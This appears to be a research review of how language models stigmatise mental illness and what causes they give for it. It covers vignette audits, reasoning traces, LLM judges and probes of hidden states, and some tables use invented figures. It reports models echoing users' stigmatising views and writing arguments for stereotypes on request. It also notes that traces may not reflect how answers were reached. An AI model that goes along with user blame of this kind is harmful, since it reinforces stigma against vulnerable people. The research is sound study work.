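| Daily troubles | Mental illness likely | Failure to recognise ordinary worries |
| Any of the three disorders | Mental illness unlikely | Failure to recognise a disorder |
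| Any of the three disorders | Genes unlikely | Factual error |
| Depression | Stress unlikely | Factual error |
| Depression | Low serotonin likely | Factual error |
| Depression | Chemical imbalance likely | None without a follow-up question |
| Any of the three disorders | Bad character likely | Unfounded blame |
| Any | God's will likely or unlikely | None |

A model fails most clearly when it calls the daily troubles vignette a mental illness. The person in that vignette sometimes feels worried or a little sad, has some trouble sleeping and otherwise gets along well. A chatbot that treats this as an illness could send healthy people looking for treatment they don't need. Moore and colleagues found no stigma towards this control, but that doesn't rule out the mistake, because a model might call the person ill and still answer that it would live next door to them. Researchers must also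 count the times a model misses a real illness. Otherwise a model could pass by never identifying any illness, and people who need treatment might not seek it.

Whether to fail a model for rating bad character a likely cause is more debatable, because research on causes can't show that the answer is false. It should still count as a failure. The person in the alcohol vignette has tried several times to cut down and has suffered withdrawal symptoms, and nothing in the text suggests a bad person. The vignette doesn't mention the person's genes either, yet the audit expects the model to call them a likely cause. That guess is supported by a large body of research on other people, while the guess about character has no comparable support. A model can explain to a user that some people regard addiction as a moral failing without adopting that view.

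The chemical imbalance item is too vague to score alone because it names no chemical. The researchers should also ask how likely it is that the person's depression comes from having too little serotonin. An answer of "likely" is an error. If the model rates low serotonin as unlikely but an unspecified imbalance as likely, its answers are contestable but not clearly wrong. A model that attributes even the daily troubles to a chemical imbalance is making a different mistake, because it treats ordinary unhappiness as a brain disorder.

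These failures should be scored separately. With a single total, a model that blamed one drinker in ten might get the same score as a model that told one depressed person in ten about low serotonin, even though their developers would need to fix different things.

### Do biological answers go with less rejection?

A model that often gives genetic and chemical causes for mental illness may still give stigmatising answers. The American surveys found no significant link between biological beliefs and less rejection. GPT-4o could identify mental health problems in the vignettes but still gave many stigmatising answers about the people who had them. A model may have learned the accepted facts about heredity from textbooks and its assumptions about violence from the news.

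An audit can test the connection, but the obvious calculation is misleading. The next table again uses invented figures.

| Condition | Genes likely | Unwilling to work with the person | Violence towards others likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Alcohol dependence | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Depression | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Daily troubles | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In these figures, the more often the model cites genes, the more often it rejects the person. But schizophrenia is both highly heritable and widely feared, so the pattern could appear even if the model's answers about genes were unrelated to its answers about contact. The researchers should compare answers within each condition. For example, they could check whether the model's answers show less willingness to work with the person on versions of the schizophrenia vignette where it rates genes "very likely" than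 on versions where it rates them "somewhat likely". This won't work if the model gives the same answer about genes every time, which is quite possible for schizophrenia.

A better method is to vary the explanation, as experimenters have done with people. One version of the vignette would say that John inherited his problem, another would say that it followed a period of severe stress, and a third would give no explanation. The researchers would then ask the remaining questions. Many experiments with people lacked the version without an explanation, but it is easy to add when testing a model. The results for schizophrenia might look like these, which are also invented.

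| Added explanation | Responsible for the problem | Unwilling to work with John | Violence towards others likely | Recovery unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Inherited | 0% | 80% | 55% | 50% |
| Severe stress | 10% | 70% | 40% | 20% |

Here the genetic explanation removes the little blame in the model's answers, makes them much more pessimistic and doesn't change the willingness they express to work with John. The stress explanation does better on every measure except blame, which it doesn't change.

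A real model could produce this pattern without fearing John or having an essentialist theory of genes. It might only have learned that people who write about inherited illness also tend to write about permanence. Either way, the chatbot might give a gloomier forecast to a patient who mentioned a family history of schizophrenia than to one with identical symptoms who mentioned losing a job.

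## Blame and causal explanation in the text models write

A multiple-choice answer shows little about the reasons behind it. Suppose two models both rate bad character "not very likely" as the cause of John's drinking. One writes that withdrawal symptoms make it hard for anyone to stop, and the other that John went to college and doesn't sound like that sort of person. The two answers get the same score, but the second reason would count against a drinker who left school at 14. People who ask a chatbot about drinking also read whole paragraphs, so researchers have begun to examine the text that models write. So far they have mostly searched it for stigma and paid little attention to the causes it gives.

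### Reasoning traces

Sankar and colleagues asked eight models to reason in a scratchpad, choose an option and justify it in at most 120 words. They used the four American vignettes and added descriptions of bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, an eating disorder and psychosis. Each model answered 336 prompts, one for each combination of the eight vignettes, three levels of education and 14 questions.

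Two clinical psychologists drew up eight categories of stigma, including dangerousness, incompetence, hopelessness and moral failing. They scored a sample of the reasoning traces from 1 (no stigma) to 5 (overt stigma). A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then applied the scheme to all the traces. On 100 traces that the clinicians checked, 98 of its tags were right, 5 were wrong, and it missed 9. Its F1 score, which combines the share of tags that were right with the share of stigma found, was 93.3%.

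All eight models' traces contained stigma more often than their chosen answers did. For example, one model was "probably willing" to have Mary, who has depression, marry into the family. Its reasons were that depression is treatable and that "the ethical stance opposes stigma". The therapist prompt widened this gap because it usually improved the chosen answers but made most models' traces worse. A developer who checked only the answers would wrongly conclude that the prompt was safe to use.

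Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted stigma. They counted a trace as stigmatising if any phrase in it scored at least 2, meaning "low stigma", but counted an answer only if the model chose one of the two unfavourable options. When they required a score of at least 3, the Llama models' traces were no more stigmatising than their answers, though the gap remained for most other models.

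A trace also may not show why the model gave its answer. Sankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' written reasoning did not match what determined their output. The traces are good evidence that models produce stigmatising text, but weaker evidence that a stereotype led to a particular answer.

BetterHelp funded the research and employs the researchers. It sells therapy, so it may benefit from evidence that people shouldn't rely on general-purpose chatbots instead. But the team released its data and code, so others can check the results.

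### Ordinary worries treated as symptoms

Moore and colleagues had found no stigma towards the daily troubles vignette in models' answers. In 42 traces per model for this vignette, the judge gave 18 tags to Claude Opus 4.5 and 40 to 58 to each of the other models. A trace can have several tags. Most of these tags were for treating normal behaviour as a sign of illness. In one trace, the model wrote that the man's struggles were "manageable", which made him "a plausible candidate for a friendship". Models also treated normal behaviour this way without the therapist prompt, but less often.

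The same category is less convincing for some of the new vignettes. In the eating disorder vignette, a man tracks every calorie, sometimes refuses to eat out and fears losing control if he allows himself one treat. A model wrote that he "shows signs of an eating disorder" and got a severity score of 3 for ignoring the online wellness culture that might make his behaviour normal. But the researchers wrote the vignette to represent an eating disorder, so the model received a stigma tag for recognising it. Eating disorders and bipolar disorder were among the conditions with the most tags, mainly in this category. Their high totals may reflect ambiguous vignettes as much as prejudice in the models.

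### No sign of moral failing or hopelessness

The clinicians found no examples of two of their eight categories, moral failing and hopelessness about recovery. This could be encouraging, because blame and pessimism are two of the main problems with causal explanations.

Sankar and colleagues warn that their questions may have failed to bring out these beliefs. That seems likely for hopelessness, since none of the 14 questions is about recovery. It seems less likely for moral failing, because one question is directly about whether the person's bad character caused the situation.

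The evidence is thin for a different reason. The clinicians looked at 100 traces that a model had already flagged and kept 49 as clear examples of stigma. None of the 49 fitted either category, so the researchers dropped both and used the other six for their main analysis. The judge therefore seems not to have looked for moral failing in the full set of traces. With no cases among 49 examples, the true share could still be as high as about 6%. All 16 examples in the paper also come from questions about contact or violence, not causes. The traces are public, so someone could settle the matter fairly easily by reading the models' answers to the bad character question.

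### When a model raises a stereotype and then overrides it

Mary's case raises the question of whether a trace should count as stigmatising if the model ends up accepting the person. Considering an objection and rejecting it is normally a sign of careful thought. A therapist does nothing wrong by asking whether a client might be violent and concluding from the evidence that they are not.

Sankar and colleagues reply that they never saw a model identify a stereotype as unfounded and discard it on clinical grounds. Instead, the models gave more weight to some other consideration. The stereotype could therefore affect the answer when that consideration is missing. For example, if Mary is acceptable because depression is treatable, someone whose depression has resisted treatment may not be.

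This is a good argument for counting such traces, but it is also a prediction that the researchers didn't test. They could have added a sentence to the vignette saying that Mary had tried three treatments without success. If the model's answer then changed to being unwilling to have her in the family, the remark about treatment had affected its original answer. If the answer stayed the same, it probably hadn't. This test would also help show whether traces reflect how models reach their answers.

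Until someone runs that test, the fairest method is to count separately the traces that endorse a stereotype, those that outweigh it and those that reject it. For example, "He may be dangerous, but he is getting help" outweighs the stereotype but still links illness to danger. A trace that says "People often assume that someone who hears voices is dangerous, but nothing here suggests it" rejects that link and shouldn't count as stigma.

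### Agreeing with the user

Users bring their own explanations to a conversation, and models may go along with them. *Auditing LLM Responses to Harmful Stereotypes Targeting Mental Health Groups* (Dutta, Magu and colleagues, 2026) asked a range of open-weight models to justify stereotypes about people with mental illness and restrictions on their rights. Several widely used models endorsed harmful stereotypes, at rates that varied between model families, versions of the same model and conditions.

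Asking a model to justify a stereotype partly tests whether it follows instructions. A model that argues that addicts are weak may also argue against that view when asked, so the results don't show what it would write without such a request. They do suggest that a user who already blames a relative can get a fluent argument for doing so.

In *SDARE-BENCH*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied less explicit requests. They used models to write 1,138 single-user messages and 1,388 four-person conversations, each ending with a request for help. Some contained stigma, and others were controls without stigma. Eight models wrote free-text replies. Experts labelled 1,392 of the replies, and the researchers trained a smaller model on these to judge the rest. It agreed with the experts 91% of the time on whether a reply expressed stigma.

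On average, 31% of replies to single users and 69% of replies to groups expressed stigma. When the user was stigmatising somebody else, 69% of replies expressed stigma, compared with 25% when users stigmatised themselves and 13% when the user was the target. In group conversations where one person expressed stigma and the other three all agreed, 97.5% of replies did too. The models almost never introduced stigma into a conversation that had none, doing so 14 times in total.

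These figures cover 93 stigmatised characteristics, so they may not hold for mental illness alone. All eight models are open-weight, and none was among the strongest of 2026. But if chatbots follow users' explanations in the same way, a father who blames his son's drinking on laziness could get a more blaming answer than the son would. Surveys that describe a stranger in neutral terms can't detect this difference.

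Fong and colleagues also tested the models on an existing set of questions that allowed only "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Just 2.37% of those answers were biased, and the researchers suggest that fixed formats may miss stigma that appears in open conversation. The fixed questions also described different situations, which may explain part of the difference. Gueorguieva and Caliskan, who had removed "can't tell" from the same questions, found much more bias in their three models, from 11% for groups defined by characteristics such as age to 60% for groups that people see as threatening. The two studies did not test all the same models, but a low score on fixed questions may depend largely on whether the model can avoid answering.

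### Why moderation tools miss it

Companies use moderation tools to catch harmful text automatically. Dutta and colleagues found that widely used tools often missed the discriminatory replies in their test. Most such tools look for insults, threats and hatred, but a sentence such as "I'd wait until he has shown he can stay sober before trusting him with work" contains none of these.

Baes and colleagues measured this problem in texts written by people, running classifiers for negative sentiment, hate speech and toxicity on their 470 news and Reddit texts. None of the scores was reliably associated with the experts' judgments. Someone can write angrily about poor psychiatric care without stigmatising patients, or stigmatise them in a kind tone by writing about them as if they were children.

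Gueorguieva and Caliskan tested guardrail models, which screen users' requests before the main model answers. They assumed that blocking a request would have prevented any biased answer to it. On that assumption, the three guardrails reduced biased answers by 10.4%, 7.8% and 1.4%. Groups that people see as more dangerous still received more bias.

Better screening of requests might not help much. One test question comes from a family doctor asking whether to refuse a new patient with a stigmatised condition. A guardrail that blocked the question would leave the doctor without advice, when a good answer could have persuaded the doctor to accept the patient. The case for blocking questions about causes is even weaker, because people need to be able to ask whether depression is their own fault.

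### Finding blame in what people write

Researchers need examples of blame before they can detect it automatically in models' text. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What is Stigma Attributed to?*, collected examples through chatbot interviews with 684 people. The chatbot made small talk with each person, then told them a story about Avery, who has major depression and is struggling at work and with friends. It asked seven questions based on Corrigan's attribution model, covering responsibility, anger, pity, fear, helping, social distance and forced hospitalisation.

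The question on responsibility is whether Avery's situation is "primarily a result of their actions". People who gave short replies got follow-up questions about their reasons or about whether mental illness is a personal weakness. Two trained annotators then read the resulting 4,141 excerpts and decided which of the seven kinds of stigma, if any, each contained.

This corpus fits attribution theory more closely than most collections of online abuse do, and it records participants' backgrounds. But its labels show only whether a participant blames Avery, not what else they think caused the depression. A participant who attributes the depression to Avery's parents and one who attributes it to serotonin could both receive the label "non-stigmatizing". The interviews are public, so other researchers could label the causes too.

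Even trained readers may disagree about harder cases. One participant said they would rent a home to Avery but might have to think more about sharing one. The annotators labelled this as social distance, while GPT-4o labelled it as not stigmatising. Meng and colleagues count this as a model error, but GPT-4o's label is defensible because many people would think carefully before sharing a home with anyone who was struggling.

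A model can learn to reproduce such labels without learning to recognise stigma elsewhere. Baes and colleagues trained a small model on Meng and colleagues' interviews. It correctly classified about 92% of other excerpts from the interviews but only 31% of Baes and colleagues' own 470 texts. It flagged about 357 of the 470 as stigmatising but still missed 28 of the 87 that contained stigma. Every interview question asks for an opinion about a person with depression, so the model may have learned to flag any such opinion.

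Larger models did better on the 470 texts but still flagged far too many as stigmatising. The table shows how many of the 87 stigmatising texts each model found and how many of the other 383 it wrongly flagged. Both counts are calculated from the published rates. "Full instructions" means a definition of stigma, examples and the rules the experts had used for hard cases.

| Model | Found, basic instruction | Wrongly flagged, basic instruction | Found, full instructions | Wrongly flagged, full instructions |
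|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57 | 127 | 31 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 82 | 43 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 102 | 48 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 192 | 65 | 135 |

The full instructions made three of the models more cautious, but they also missed more real stigma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found barely a third of it. DeepSeek found more stigma but also flagged more harmless texts. Accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a detector, because a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 81.5% of the texts, more than any model in the table under either set of instructions.

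Some of the errors concern causes. Models flagged a reasonable question about whether cannabis use could lead to schizophrenia, but missed a text that blamed the person by dismissing ADHD as "an excuse". A detector with these faults could penalise a chatbot for merely discussing causes and overlook blame that is politely worded.

The benchmark contains too few examples of blame to show how well models detect it. The experts labelled only two texts as blaming the person and three as treating the condition as controllable, although they labelled 14 as describing a moral or character flaw. These numbers don't show that blame is rare online, because the researchers deliberately chose many of the texts to include stigma or difficult cases. Models also tended to confuse blame with related categories, for example mistaking personal responsibility for trivialisation and controllability for personal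 responsibility.

### Models as judges

Researchers use language models to judge replies because tens of thousands are too many for people to read. The models' agreement with experts appears high in some studies, but it depends heavily on how the researchers measured it.

In Sankar and colleagues' study, the clinicians could see the judge's tags and severity scores when they checked them. This may have raised their agreement with the judge, because people often accept a plausible suggestion that they wouldn't have made themselves. The researchers also accepted a severity score if it was within one point of the clinicians' own. The check might therefore count a tag as correct when the judge scored a phrase 2 and the clinicians would have given it 1, even though a 2 is enough to make a trace count as stigmatising and a 1 means no stigma.

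The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the eight models tested. It gave its own traces for daily troubles the fewest tags, 18 compared with at least 40 for each of the others. Opus may write more carefully about ordinary worries, or it may judge its own writing more leniently. The published check doesn't report errors by model, so it can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers tried Gemini 3 Pro as an alternative judge on 30 examples, where it missed more stigma. It would have been more informative to have Gemini judge Opus's traces for daily troubles.

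The model that is the best judge for one task may not be the best for another. Fong and colleagues compared two models' ratings of test conversations with psychologists' ratings, and an older Llama model came closer to the psychologists than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Some studies publish automatic judgments that no expert has confirmed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports 3,128 stereotype flags that a program raised in models' answers to clinical questions. They included 253 for assumptions about lifestyle, 193 about mental health and 113 about family history. These categories are close to causal attributions, since a model's answer may explain the symptoms by an assumed drinking habit or family illness. But 1,932 flags fell into "Other", and clinicians checked none of the severity ratings. The paper recommends using such flags to decide which answers people should review first.

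Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. In Baes and colleagues' study, experts initially agreed about two-thirds of the time on whether a text contained stigma, and models made the most errors on the texts the experts had found difficult. Some of the models' apparent errors therefore reflect real uncertainty about what stigma is.

### Responsibility and blame inside models

Yu and colleagues took a different approach and examined the calculations inside a model that lead it to blame someone. Their study was about responsibility and blame in general, not mental illness, and used scenarios from psychological research on attribution and from disputes posted on Reddit.

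In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows, but chooses that building anyway. The models had to rate each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none. Two psychology experts had rated the same people, and the researchers kept only the 7,639 questions on which the experts agreed.

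Of the 32 models, Grok-4.3 matched the experts most often, on 58% of questions. Most models matched them less often on blame than on responsibility. Larger open models tended to match the experts more often, but they also differed in ways other than size.

The researchers then examined the hidden states of five small models, each with at most about 8 billion parameters. A hidden state here is the set of numbers a model computes just before it writes its rating. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a scenario had a certain feature, such as harm that the person could have prevented. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

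The probes detected all five features tested, though not equally well. They were right almost 90% of the time for intention and obligation (whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm) in the larger of the five models. Results for controllability varied more between models.

A model could hold this information without using it, so Yu and colleagues tested whether altering the information changed the model's ratings as attribution theory predicts. They shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that the probe associated with a feature and compared the effect with that of shifts in random directions. Strengthening intention or obligation reliably raised ratings of responsibility and blame, and weakening them lowered the ratings. Controllability had the fewest reliable effects.

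This is surprising because controllability is central to Weiner's theory. However, the strict test required more than half of the individual ratings for each feature to change in the predicted direction, so it may have missed a weaker influence of controllability.

If the same pattern holds for mental illness, it could matter most for addiction. Yu and colleagues define intention as acting deliberately, whatever outcome the person wants. By that definition, the man in the alcohol vignette acts intentionally each time he takes another drink, although withdrawal symptoms limit his ability to stop. A model that gives weight to his intention but little to his withdrawal symptoms would tend to blame him. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could by applying the same probes to the alcohol vignette with and without the sentence about withdrawal.

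### Open answers about causes

None of these studies measured which causes a chatbot gives when someone asks why they are depressed or hear voices. A search found no study devoted to how often chatbots offer the chemical imbalance explanation in open answers. Religious explanations may be just as little studied.

The closest evidence is in an appendix to Sankar and colleagues' paper. When the prompt told models to act as therapists, they sometimes interpreted religious practices as possible psychiatric symptoms. They also attributed conditions too readily to biological factors such as abnormal neurotransmitters. Both patterns disappeared without the therapist prompt. The paper doesn't report how often either occurred.

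The researchers removed these examples before settling their categories because they considered them a product of the prompt rather than a bias of the models. This is an odd decision for a study of mental health products. The researchers themselves note that many such products tell models to act as therapists, so real clients could receive these explanations. It is also debatable whether the neurotransmitter examples are stigma. Telling someone that abnormal brain chemistry caused their depression overstates the evidence, but whether it stigmatises them depends on how it affects blame, fear and hope.

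The religious examples are also hard to judge. In the psychosis vignette, a man prays from early morning until late at night, has left his job and believes God is preparing him for something greater. He denies hearing an actual voice and says he feels well. A model may insult a devout man if it calls this a symptom, or miss an illness if it calls it ordinary faith. The best reply would probably include questions about what his life was like before and what his religious community thinks of the change.

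A study of open answers could start with questions people really ask, such as "Why am I depressed?" or "Is my brother's drinking his own fault?" The researchers would record each cause the chatbot mentions and whether the chatbot asserts, reports or denies that cause. "Your serotonin is low", "many people believe that depression comes from low serotonin" and "low serotonin does not explain depression" contain the same key words, but only the first gives the user a false explanation. A model could do most of this sorting if people checked a sample without seeing the model's labels.

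The researchers should also vary what the user already believes. One version of the question might add that a doctor blamed a chemical imbalance, another that a pastor blamed sin, and a third would add nothing. Since the models in Fong and colleagues' study often agreed with the user, a chatbot that answers the neutral question carefully might still agree with the doctor or the pastor.
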